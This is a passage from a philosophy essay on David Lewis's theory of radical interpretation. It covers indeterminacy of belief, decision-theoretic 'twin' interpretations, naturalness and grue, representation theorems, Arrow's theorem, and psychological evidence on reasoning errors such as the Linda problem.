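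"Ionlay!" means the same thing on all three interpretations, and both the deception and the game depend on that meaning. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, says that a storyteller normally purports to be telling the truth about things he knows. In the game, Karl similarly pretends to be truthful. By Berstler's definition he isn't lying, because he doesn't put the claim forward as a serious contribution to the conversation.

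To choose between the interpretations, the interpreter goes back to Charity and Rationalization. If Karl had just heard a roar, then in his place she would have believed there was a lion, so the play-acting interpretation is hard to defend. If he had heard only crickets, then on the honest interpretation he would have a belief that nothing in his evidence explains. His next actions, and what he would have done without the meat, may decide between the two.

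Once she has learned that Karl usually cares about telling the truth, she can learn a great deal from what he says. If he is up a tree, he may be afraid of a lion or a leopard, and she can tell which from his shout. But even if she asks him what he meant, she still has to work out what he wants. If his friends come back and he says, "I was only playing", that may be true, or he may be saying it because they have caught him with the meat.

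## When several interpretations fit equally well

More evidence often settles what someone thinks. If Karl climbs a tree after shouting "Ionlay!", he was probably not joking. But Lewis's imaginary interpreter already has every physical fact about Karl. If two interpretations of him still satisfy every principle equally well, no further evidence will decide between them, and his beliefs are indeterminate between the two.

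A little of this indeterminacy is harmless, for example if there is no fact about whether Karl's degree of belief in rain is 0.20 or 0.21. It would be much worse if there were no fact about whether he expects rain at all.

### Rabbits, thieves and perfect ties

Lewis accepts that the meanings of single words may be indeterminate even when those of whole sentences are not. Quine pointed out that "gavagai" might apply to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, since the two always occur together. An interpreter who prefers the parts can adjust her other translations to match, so that the phrase for "is the same as" becomes "belongs to the same animal as". Every sentence is then true in the same circumstances as before. Under the principle of Generativity, the rules should be simple, but Lewis doubts that this is enough to decide between the two interpretations.

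He also accepts that the principles can conflict, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Suppose a woman steals a scarf and drops it in a bin outside the shop. Rationalization favours ascribing to her a desire for the scarf, or at least for stealing it. Charity counts against ascribing either desire, because she has no use for the scarf and dreads being caught. Interpreters could weigh the two principles differently, and several of the resulting compromises may be equally good.

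Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs, his desires or what his sentences mean. He knows of no convincing example, and he says that if you prove the known principles allow such a tie, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

He calls this his credo, and it makes some sense. The principles are supposed to state what everyone already knows about belief, so if everyone can tell that Karl expects rain, a list that leaves this open is incomplete. But the credo doesn't specify the missing principles, and a short calculation shows that the interpreter will need some.

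### An exact twin

Many combinations of belief and desire can explain why Karl takes his umbrella. An interpreter can distinguish most of them by asking what he would have done if the forecast had been different, or by offering him a bet. But we can also construct a rival to an ordinary interpretation of Karl that fits the results of all these tests equally well. The table gives one such pair.

| | Ordinary interpretation | Twin |
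|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief in rain | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Utility of carrying the umbrella in rain | −1 | −4 |
| Utility of leaving it in rain | −10 | −40 |
| Utility of carrying it on a dry day | −1 | about −0.84 |
| Utility of leaving it on a dry day | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected utility of carrying it** | **−1** | **−1** |
| **Expected utility of leaving it** | **−2** | **−2** |

To make the twin, let P(s) be Karl's degree of belief in a state of the world s, such as rain, and let U(a, s) be the utility of doing act a in that state. Choose a positive number k(s) for each state, so that the new degrees of belief below still add up to 1:

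- new degree of belief in s = k(s) × P(s)
- new utility of a in s = U(a, s) ÷ k(s)

In the table, k is 0.25 for rain and 1.1875 for a dry day. To find an expected utility, we multiply the degree of belief in each state by the utility of the act in that state, so k cancels out. The method works for any number of acts and states, as long as the acts don't influence which state occurs.

The twin also survives new evidence. Suppose that on both interpretations Karl thinks dark clouds have a probability of 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.15 if it isn't. When he sees dark clouds, his degree of belief in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.6 on the ordinary interpretation and from 0.05 to 0.24 on the twin. The expected utilities of carrying and leaving the umbrella become −1 and −6 on the first, and −1.6 and −9.6 on the second. The twin's figures are both 1.6 times as large, so they put the two acts in the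 same order. In general, for any evidence e:

expected utility on the twin after e = expected utility on the ordinary interpretation after e × (ordinary probability of e ÷ twin's probability of e)

The factor on the right is the same for every act, so any evidence that changes the ranking of acts on one interpretation also changes it on the other. So we can't tell the two interpretations apart by asking what Karl would have done if he had seen something else.

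The bet on chocolate, which pays ten bars if it rains for a price of one, doesn't help either. Earlier we assumed that a bar is worth the same to Karl in any weather, say 1. On the ordinary interpretation, accepting is then worth 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. But the twin divides the value of chocolate by k as well, so a bar is worth 4 to Karl in the rain and about 0.84 on a dry day. Accepting is worth 0.05 × 36 − 0.95 × 0.84, which is also 1. (Researchers in machine learning have proved a parallel result about inferring goals from behaviour.)

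### Fit and humanity

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, divides the rules of interpretation into two groups. One group, the principles of fit, matches the content of a mental state to its typical causes and effects. For example, an intention to raise one's hand typically causes the hand to go up. This group includes rationalization and the part of charity that concerns learning from evidence.

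Lewis uses a different construction from the twin to show that principles of fit are not enough. Call two possible worlds equivalent if Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. In one of two equivalent worlds, the parts of the universe that he never observes are much like the parts he does. In the other, they are full of horrors. Suppose an interpreter gives these worlds the following degrees of belief and utilities, and then swaps them between the worlds.

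| | Before: degree of belief | Before: utility | After: degree of belief | After: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 0.09 | 10 | 0.01 | −50 |
| World with hidden horrors | 0.01 | −50 | 0.09 | 10 |

Together the two worlds have a probability of 0.10 and contribute 0.4 to Karl's expected utilities, both before and after the swap. Nothing he sees or does distinguishes the two worlds, so the swap doesn't change how well the interpretation fits. But under the new interpretation, Karl is pleased to believe that the hidden horrors are nine times as likely as their absence.

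To exclude interpretations like this one, Lewis adds principles of humanity, which are presumptions about what someone who has lived Karl's life could reasonably believe and want. They constrain the content of his attitudes directly, regardless of how he behaves. Elliott finds three kinds in Lewis's work. The first limits basic desires. Lewis thought, for example, that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. The second limits which hypotheses a person finds plausible before seeing any evidence, and so rules out interpreting someone as expecting the future to be unlike the past. The third rules out contrived contents, such as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. All of these presumptions can give way if enough counts against them.

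In the umbrella case, they also exclude the twin. Suppose it has rained on one day in five throughout Karl's life, and the interpreter ascribes the twin's beliefs to him every morning. On this interpretation, Karl conditionalizes faultlessly, but his priors keep him expecting rain only one day in twenty, though he has seen it four times as often. His desires are also strange, because he cares nearly five times as much about everything, including chocolate, when it rains.

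Other rival interpretations are harder to dismiss. Suppose Karl buys insurance against a serious illness. Perhaps he thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of falling ill and would value money equally whether ill or well. He would behave the same way if he put the chance at 5 per cent and thought a pound would be worth 2 to him if ill and 0.95 if well. Both are sensible views about money and illness, and his family's medical history might support either estimate, so we can't choose between them by their fit with his behaviour or by the principle of humanity.

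What Karl says might break the tie. If he tells his wife that he puts the chance at one in ten, then on the 5 per cent interpretation he is misreporting his own opinion, which fits poorly with a convention of truthfulness. But the interpreter can use this evidence only if she considers his words and beliefs together. In Lewis's preferred order she settles his beliefs first, so she would face the tie before she could use his words to break it. This is a reason to prefer Lewis's fallback method, which tests complete interpretations against all the principles at once.

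Karl may never have put a number on his degree of belief, even privately. In that case, it seems better to accept that it is indeterminate within a range than to hope for an undiscovered principle that would settle it. Elliott notes that Lewis expected folk psychology to leave unusual cases unsettled. But insurance is a common case, so some ordinary beliefs are indeterminate too.

### Green and grue

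The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a contrived property. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expected all emeralds to be grue would therefore expect those not examined before 2100 to be blue.

According to Lewis, an interpreter should presume that Karl expects green emeralds. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, and Lewis calls a property more natural the more its instances have in common. He thinks naturalness is objective, and that more natural properties are more eligible to be what someone is thinking about.

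He applies the idea to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. When Karl sees a plus sign in his arithmetic homework, he intends to add. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever either number is above a certain limit. If Karl has never worked with numbers that large, all his past answers fit quaddition too. Asking what he would do with larger numbers may not help, because he might put his homework aside and complain that it was too hard.

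Lewis defends the naive answer that when the numbers get big, adding means going on in the same way as before, while quadding means doing something different. Addition is more natural, so Karl intends to add unless something counts against it. He could intend to quadd, perhaps to tease philosophers, but he would have to go out of his way to do so.

For Lewis, a mental state has whatever content the best interpretation gives it, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation good. He therefore doesn't treat the preference for natural properties as a psychological discovery about what people happen to think about, or as a gamble that interpreters take without evidence. He also says that without an objective distinction between natural and unnatural properties, the problem of interpretation would have no solution.

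Lewis gave naturalness this large role in a reply to Hilary Putnam. Putnam had argued that any consistent theory comes out true on countless interpretations of its words, provided the world contains enough things for the words to refer to. Lewis answered that interpretations which assign natural properties to the words are better than the rest. Putnam objected that any such rule is only more theory, whose own words need interpreting. As Stalnaker explains, Lewis replies that a correct interpretation must conform to the rule, whether or not the speaker has ever stated it. Stalnaker finds this wholly persuasive, but he doubts that the rest of the theory carries over from language to thought.

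Elliott thinks later writers have overemphasized naturalness, which he counts as only one of the principles of humanity, and not an especially important one. The examples mostly support him. Mud is no more contrived than soup, so naturalness can't be what makes the craving for mud unintelligible. Someone who expects the next swan to be black because all the others were white is thinking about ordinary colours, and the twin's beliefs are about ordinary things too, rain and umbrellas.

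Naturalness, or something very like it, does seem necessary to choose between hypotheses about emeralds. Twenty green emeralds fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue equally well. An interpreter can say that reasonable people give the second a lower prior, but asked why, she will probably say that it treats emeralds differently for no good reason, which is the distinction Lewis wanted naturalness to draw.

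### Can preferences alone reveal beliefs?

The twin may seem to conflict with the representation theorems of decision theory. These theorems apply to people whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must also prefer tea to milk. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, there are degrees of belief and utilities on which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Some of the theorems also show that only one set of degrees of belief fits the preferences in this way.

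Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that Lewis's project depends on such a theorem and that none of the existing ones is suitable. Each has at least one of three faults:

- **Underdetermination:** it allows several conflicting interpretations of the same preferences.
- **Inapplicability:** its axioms are so demanding that no real person comes close to satisfying them.
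- **Inaccessibility:** it relies on preferences or beliefs that the interpreter could not work out from the physical facts.

Lewis referred to the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, and the theorem for that theory suffers from underdetermination. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of someone who considers two prospects: snow in London this December together with a successful career, and snow in Copenhagen together with a successful career. Jeffrey's theory includes preferences between pieces of news that a person can't bring about, so it allows fewer twins than choices alone do. But it still allows some. Take the utility of learning nothing new as 0, and multiply every degree of belief by 1 + U/4, where U is the utility of the prospect. Then divide every utility by the same factor. (This requires that nothing Karl considers has a utility as low as −4.)

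| | Degree of belief | Utility | New degree of belief | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London snow and a successful career | 0.25 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Copenhagen snow and a successful career | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |

Karl's preferences are the same in both cases, but in the first he thinks the Copenhagen prospect likelier and in the second the London one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't mention that this reversal is possible only if he likes one prospect better than the other. The formula multiplies the probabilities of two equally good prospects by the same factor, so it can't change which is likelier. If Karl doesn't care where it snows, his preferences determine which prospect he thinks likelier.

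The underdetermination disappears if Karl's utilities have no upper or lower limit. The factor 1 + U/4 would then give a negative degree of belief to anything with a utility below −4, and every other factor of this kind would also make some degrees of belief negative. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say, it is hard to believe that people have utilities like this, or that they would need to in order to have beliefs.

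Leonard Savage's theorem yields unique degrees of belief, but it requires preferences about acts that give the same, equally desirable result in every state of the world. This requirement excludes the twin, for whom chocolate is better in the rain. Such acts are also impossible. Even in a relaxed version of the requirement, which needs only two of them, each act would have to give the same result whether a meteorite kills everyone soon or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reasonably doubt that anyone must have preferences about such acts in order to have beliefs.

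Other theorists add information to Jeffrey's framework. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person thinks is more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, someone might rather learn that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine than that if there is beef there will be beer. An interpreter can offer Karl chicken with wine or beef with beer, but it is hard to see how any choice could reveal which conditional he would rather learn.

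Elliott replies that Lewis never needed a representation theorem. A person can conform to Jeffrey's decision theory without satisfying all its axioms, some of which are needed only for the theorem's proof. Nothing in folk psychology implies that preferences alone fix beliefs, either. Elliott agrees that they often don't, and says this is why Lewis also relied on evidence and on what it is reasonable to believe. In the snow example, Karl may have spent years reading about winters in both cities. If snow is more common in Copenhagen, charity favours the interpretation on which he thinks so.

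Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate this appeal to charity and object that the interpreter would first have to know how Karl understands his evidence and what he believed before he had any. Elliott replies, as he did about Karl's experiences and options, that the interpreter can work out all these things together.

Elliott's reply succeeds as a defence of Lewis. The trilemma is a strong argument against deriving beliefs from choices alone, but Lewis didn't try to do that. The reply doesn't guarantee a unique interpretation, however. When Karl has little evidence about the two cities, reasonable priors may favour either one, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are right that naturalness can't decide between them, since snow in London is no more natural than snow in Copenhagen. They assume that Karl may still definitely think snow is likelier in one city, in which case a theory that leaves the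 question open is false. Lewis can answer that if nothing in Karl's evidence, behaviour or speech favours either city, there may be no fact about which he thinks likelier.

### Principles as voters

Even if the principles are the right ones, the interpreter has to combine them. Hattiangadi argues that any one of them, taken alone, allows bizarre interpretations to tie with the correct one. She therefore treats the principles as voters who rank the interpretations, and asks how to turn their rankings into a verdict. Suppose the voters rank three interpretations, A, B and C, like this:

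| | Charity | Rationalization | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so there is no winner.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem, according to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one overall ranking. He required that a rule respect unanimous preferences, that no single voter always get their way, and that the overall order of any two options depend only on how the voters rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that no rule meets all these conditions except in the simplest cases. Hattiangadi concludes that Arrow's theorem, or a variant of it, prevents the interpreter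 from finding the best interpretation overall.

Elliott replies in part that Charity and Rationalization are the wrong principles to use, because neither depends on how Karl would have acted if he had had different evidence. He would replace them with fit and humanity. Fit comes first, and humanity serves mainly to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

Reducing the number of principles used to rank interpretations does not avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to two principles as well as to three. Giving priority to fit does avoid it, by dropping Arrow's condition against dictatorship: fit then decides the ranking whenever it favors one interpretation over another. Dictatorship would be unfair to the other voters in an election, but overruling a principle of interpretation is not unfair to anyone.

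Giving fit absolute priority would have odd results, however. Suppose Karl once says "Tuesday" when he means Wednesday. An interpretation that gave him a crazy theory of the calendar might fit his behaviour very slightly better than one that treated the word as a slip. If fit always came first, we would have to choose the crazy theory. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) study how to combine several standards into one judgement, and they consider rules of this kind too extreme for many concepts. Lewis describes fit and humanity as tilting a balance together, so he probably did not intend strict priority.

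An interpreter who wants to balance fit against reasonableness can use more information than the rankings Arrow's voters provide. She knows that the crazy theory fits only slightly better and is far less reasonable, while rankings would show only that it comes first for fit and last for reasonableness. Hedden and Nebel warn that comparing amounts on such different scales may make no sense, and they discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that extends Arrow's impossibility result to standards measured in different ways. But they argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of measurement. They also point out that an interpreter needs only the best interpretation, not a complete ranking, though they suspect that similar impossibility results may apply there too.

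The interpreter can reject many bad interpretations without weighing the principles against each other, by preferring any interpretation that does better by one principle and no worse by the others. This rules out the umbrella twin, which fits Karl's behaviour exactly as well as the ordinary interpretation but is less reasonable. It also rules out the interpretation on which Karl is pleased about the hidden horrors. Hattiangadi's problem arises only when one interpretation is better by one principle and worse by another, as with the thief and her scarf. In such cases, Lewis was willing to accept several equally good compromises.

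## Agents who reason badly or differently

An interpreter who follows Lewis can dismiss many strange interpretations of Karl because no sensible person would believe or want such things. This assumes that Karl is sensible. If he reasons badly or has values unlike hers, she may take him to be more rational than he is, or ascribe her own beliefs and values to him. This is a practical worry because psychologists have found that ordinary people often give answers that violate the rules of logic and probability.

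### Linda and the bank

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to participants. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

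Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Yet on this problem and a similar one about a man called Bill, 88 per cent of the rankings broke this rule. The participants ranged from undergraduates with no background in statistics to Stanford doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in it, and this training made no difference to the results.

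Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge probability by how well Linda matches their picture of a feminist or a bank teller. They had asked 88 other students to rank the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85 per cent of the students put feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and bank tellers last. That ranking is fine as a ranking of resemblance, since feminism does improve the match, but it is mistaken as a ranking of probabilities.

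How often people make the error depends on the design of the experiment. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite one study in which 70 per cent of people made it when they rated each statement from 0 to 100, and another in which 22 per cent did when they estimated how many people out of 100 would fit. Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found fewer errors when they paid people small sums for correct answers, and far fewer when people could discuss the problem in pairs or threes.

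Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested the frequency version on 1,032 people in an online replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. Each person answered one of four questions about Linda.

| "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are ..." | Average answer |
|---|---|
| feminists? | 58.4 |
| bank tellers? | 9.9 |
| bank tellers and feminists? | 18.8 |
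| bank tellers and are feminists? | 19.6 |

Each person in this experiment saw only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the average answers still broke the rule. For a companion story about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, the averages followed the rule. People estimated that 18.4 in 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. The Linda effect is real, but it doesn't appear with every vivid description.

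### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another famous puzzle in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other?

The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported that, of 128 university students in four early experiments, about 46 per cent chose E and 4, 33 per cent chose E alone, and 4 per cent chose E and 7.

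People do much better when the rule is familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed "beer", "Coke", 22 and 16. This time 29 of the 40 correctly turned over the beer and the 16.

### Can every answer be made rational?

If an interpreter's version of charity ruled out ascribing bad reasoning, she would have to interpret these answers differently. She might suppose that people took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, took "probable" to mean something like "fitting the description", or took "and" to mean "or".

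Some of these suggestions can be tested. If people had taken "bank tellers and feminists" to cover everyone who is either, their estimate should have been at least the 58 they gave for feminists, but it was 19. Chandrashekar and colleagues added the wording "and are" to rule out that reading, and it made almost no difference.

Marshall and Meins also describe a task that has no character sketch to mislead people. A single player must draw a blue chip from a bag of two blue and eight red. The two players on a rival team must both draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag of eight blue and two red. The single player's chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In an earlier study by Fisk and Slattery, 29 per cent of adults still said that the team would win, and it is hard to think of a word in the task that they could have misunderstood.

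People's choices in the card task are easier to interpret charitably. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater pointed out that E and 4 can be a good choice for someone who wants to learn whether vowels and even numbers go together. If both are rare, a vowel behind the 4 would be strong evidence that they do, while turning over the 7 would reveal little, because it probably has a consonant behind it. This interpretation can be tested, because it predicts when people will choose differently. Another charitable interpretation, that people read "if" as "if and only if", doesn't explain the choice, because they would then need to turn over all four cards.

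The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show human beings to be irrational. Logicians, he said, can test a proposed rule of reasoning only against people's considered intuitions about particular arguments. Psychologists must rely on the same intuitions to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence. He concluded that the logicians' theory and the psychologists' theory will agree, and that any mistakes must come from performance, meaning the tiredness, inattention or misleading circumstances that keep people from using their ability. People who make these mistakes still have the ability, just as a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar of her language.

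Some of the evidence supports Cohen, since people who correct themselves about Linda after a short conversation seem to have had the rule all along. But Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, object to the comparison with grammar because nearly everyone speaks their own language competently, whereas people differ widely in how well they reason about chances, and they improve with teaching. Methods of inference have also improved over the last 400 years, unlike English grammar.

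In one of their examples, people must say whether a day with an unusual proportion of boys is more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day or at one with 45. Most say that there is no difference. In fact, if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 55 days a year at the small hospital and 25 at the large one. Someone who has never learned that small samples vary more will get this wrong even when rested and attentive. Cohen may be right that the standards of reasoning rest on intuitions, but people have refined those intuitions over centuries, and an untrained person need not share them.

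### How much bad reasoning to allow

Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five principles of charity, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give that interpretation any special favour in advance.
3. Do not judge people irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead.
4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
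5. Never judge them irrational.

They defend the third. The Linda problem meets its condition, because the resemblance rankings show what people are doing when they misjudge the probabilities.

Thagard and Nisbett argue against the stricter principles of charity with examples of people who accept contradictions. According to one account, the Nuer of East Africa say that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. This example is weak, because someone can say that ice is water and deny that water is ice without contradicting themselves. Thagard and Nisbett's source insists that the Nuer mean the two are identical, but a charitable translator would question that. Hegel is a better example. He wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, and he meant to challenge the principle of contradiction, so a translator who made him consistent would be getting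 him wrong.

Quine worried that someone who accepts one contradiction is committed to everything, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Thagard and Nisbett answer that people may draw any logically valid inference but don't have to. Someone's beliefs may also be divided into compartments, so that a contradiction in his theology never affects how he counts his sheep.

Thagard and Nisbett admit that charity is harder to resist when an interpreter is explaining choices, because an unknown desire could justify almost any act. Critics of betting experiments, for example, have often said that people who bet badly were playing for amusement or self-esteem. Thagard and Nisbett allow such explanations only if there is separate evidence for them. They add that excessive charity can have uncharitable effects, because someone who assumes that everybody reasons well will tend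 to blame disagreements on selfishness or bad faith.

These arguments count strongly against a rule of ascribing as much rationality as possible. They don't refute improved charity, which requires interpreters to ascribe mistakes. However, Lewis's explicable errors mostly come from poor evidence or unusual training. The people who misjudged Linda had read the same few sentences as everyone else, so interpreters who follow improved charity will ascribe the error only if they would have made it too.

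### Likeness to ourselves

Stephen Stich thought all ascription of belief works this way. In a passage that Thagard and Nisbett quote, he says that anyone who describes a person in terms of beliefs presupposes that the person is relevantly similar to themselves. Interpreters can easily describe mistakes they can imagine making, such as the one about Linda, and fail only with errors they can't imagine making. On this view, charity measures how much a person resembles the interpreter, not how rational he is. An interpreter from another planet who never felt the pull of the Linda story might be unable to say what human beings believe, but this would be a fact about her. Stich later concluded that the boundary between minds people can interpret and minds they can't isn't very important.

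Daniel Dennett argued that we predict what someone will do by working out what a rational agent with that person's beliefs and goals would do. Without this assumption of rationality, he argued, we could predict nothing from a list of beliefs. Stich replied in 1981 with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand. A glass costs 12 cents, a customer hands over a quarter, and the boy gives back 11 cents instead of 13. We expect him to blush and correct his mistake when the customer points it out.

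Dennett answered that it may be impossible to say exactly what the boy believes when he makes the error. He might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he is holding two more pennies than he is, but neither belief fits well with everything else he knows. Dennett also noted that we still assume a lot of good sense in the boy, because to call the wrong change a mistake at all, we have to suppose that he can count and means to be honest. This is a good reply, but it shows only that errors need a background of competence, which can have many gaps.

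Dennett also argued that natural selection would have equipped people to reason well. Thagard and Nisbett question how much logic hunting and gathering requires. They also criticize Dennett for assuming that people's beliefs are true, but the passage they quote doesn't support this criticism. Dennett says there that a creature has the beliefs it "ought to have" given its senses, its needs and its biography. A misleading biography can give a creature false beliefs, so Dennett's rule is close to Lewis's.

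### Simulating other people

In 1989 Alvin Goldman proposed that interpreters, instead of using a rule of charity, pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires, let their own minds work on these, and ascribe the result to that person. He cited an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky about two travellers, Mr Crane and Mr Tees, who share a car to the airport and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Asked which man was more upset, 96 per cent of people said Mr Tees. They surely had no theory about missed flights, and more likely imagined how they would feel.

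As Jackman (2003) explains in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Goldman found charity implausible because people have no trouble ascribing false and even inconsistent beliefs to one another. Simulation easily accounts for this, since an interpreter who reads the description of Linda will feel that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and will expect others to think so too.

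Goldman and Lewis agree that an interpreter should start from herself and adjust for the other person's situation. But Goldman describes how people arrive at their ascriptions, while Lewis asks what makes an ascription correct, so both could be right. If the interpreter's habits of reasoning fall short of her own standards, Goldman's simulation gives her the belief she would have had in the other person's place, whereas Lewis allows her to ascribe the belief she should have had.

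Both methods fail when the interpreter misjudges how closely Karl's mind resembles hers. Suppose Karl has never studied statistics, and she asks herself what he thinks about the two hospitals. If she has taken a course, the right answer may seem so obvious that she ascribes it to him. If she hasn't, she will be right about Karl but wrong about a statistician, because she will make the same guess about both. Lewis's rule in principle corrects for this, because being in Karl's place includes having his training. But she would have to know what she would think without her own training, and people are poor judges of that.

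### Near-enough rationality

By 1994 Lewis was describing folk psychology as "a theory of imperfect, near-enough rationality", and he warned against concluding that anyone with beliefs must be an ideal calculator. The best interpretation of Karl is therefore the one that fits what people ordinarily expect of one another, including mistakes. Karl can fall short of ideal rationality because something about him is abnormal, or just because he is a typical human being. Many philosophers have instead taken Lewis to say that the best interpretation makes Karl as rational as possible, a reading Elliott calls a myth.

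This changes how the interpreter should explain Karl's answer to the Linda problem. Supposing that he has a private meaning for "probable" would make him more rational. But if he uses the word normally when he talks about dice and the weather, it is better to ascribe the mistake to him.

This mistake is hard to place in Lewis's theory. Tversky and Kahneman write of their "increasing surprise" as people kept making it in one test after another, so it was hardly a platitude, and Lewis kept laboratory findings out of the definition of belief. But he can still say that, according to common sense, people sometimes go wrong in understandable ways, such as being carried away by a good story, and leave the details to psychologists.

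Lewis represents degrees of belief as probabilities, which raises a more technical difficulty. No assignment of probabilities can give 0.2 to "feminist bank teller" and 0.1 to "bank teller", so if these are Karl's honest estimates, the interpreter can't record both. She can treat the probabilities as an approximation, or divide his beliefs into compartments, as Lewis was also willing to do.

The interpreter can also test whether Karl really thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose she offers to sell him a bet for 20p that pays £1 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and to buy a bet from him for 10p that pays £1 if Linda is a bank teller. Anyone who takes both offers loses at least 10p, whatever is true of Linda. If Karl refuses, he may only have meant that the longer description suits Linda better. If he accepts, the interpreter has better evidence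 that he has made a real error.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper argues that neurosis, weakness of will and impulse are too common for most people to count as rational even in a weakened sense, and that weakening the standard further would leave the principle nearly empty. But even approximate rationality rules out a lot of behavior. For example, a man who breaks his diet at midnight still goes to the fridge, where he believes the food is.

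### Karl with a different method

Suppose Karl learns nothing from the swans he sees. He has seen 20, all white, but is still only 0.5 confident that the next one will be white. Using the method from the earlier example, the interpreter would be 0.998 confident in his place, so improved charity ascribes 0.998 confidence to him.

She then offers him a bet in which he wins one bar of chocolate if the next swan is white and loses three if it isn't. He declines. Guided by charity, she may wrongly conclude that he dislikes gambling. She would discover her mistake by offering him a free bar and a bet against white, in which he wins three bars if the swan isn't white and loses one if it is.

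| Interpretation of Karl | Bet on white | Bet against white | Free bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| He learns as she does and likes chocolate | accepts | declines | accepts |
| He learns as she does but dislikes gambling | declines | declines | accepts |
| He learns as she does but wants less chocolate | declines | accepts | refuses |
| He learns nothing from swans and likes chocolate | declines | accepts | accepts |

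If Karl declines the bet on white and accepts the other two offers, only the last interpretation fits. The interpreter should then give up the 0.998 because Lewis treats such expectations as presumptions that other evidence can defeat.

She should next ask whether she can explain his error. If he learns normally about buses and bread, he may have a special reason to ignore swans, such as a belief that someone paints them. In that case he shares her method, and she was missing a piece of his history. If she finds no such reason, his method differs from hers, at least for swans.

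Now suppose he never learns from experience. He walks into the same glass door every morning and looks for his keys wherever he is standing. No interpretation that makes his beliefs reasonable fits what he does, and if nothing that happens to him affects what he does next, it is doubtful that he has beliefs at all. Improved charity then gives no answer, and perhaps it shouldn't. Peter Winch, whose views Steven Lukes discusses in *Different cultures different rationalities*, similarly thought that reasoning must be consistent for us to understand it, which limits how alien it can be, though this requirement leaves open what counts as consistent.

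A more serious problem is that charity can give no answer about a creature that plainly does learn. A hunter from another planet might find its prey by sensing electric fields. The interpreter could know every physical fact about the fields and still have no idea what she would have believed on sensing them, because she has never had such a sense. Lewis's later theory handles this case better because it relies on a state's typical causes and effects in creatures of that kind. If fish cause a certain state and the state causes pouncing, she can call it a belief about fish without imagining herself in the creature's place. Lewis even allows that people's brains might differ so much that Karl is the only actual member of his kind, in which case she would have only Karl to study.

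### Strange values

John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose the interpreter finds Karl doing this in a park. Since she can't see why anyone would want to count grass for its own sake, improved charity gives her a reason to look for an explicable error, such as a mistaken belief that there is a prize for the right number.

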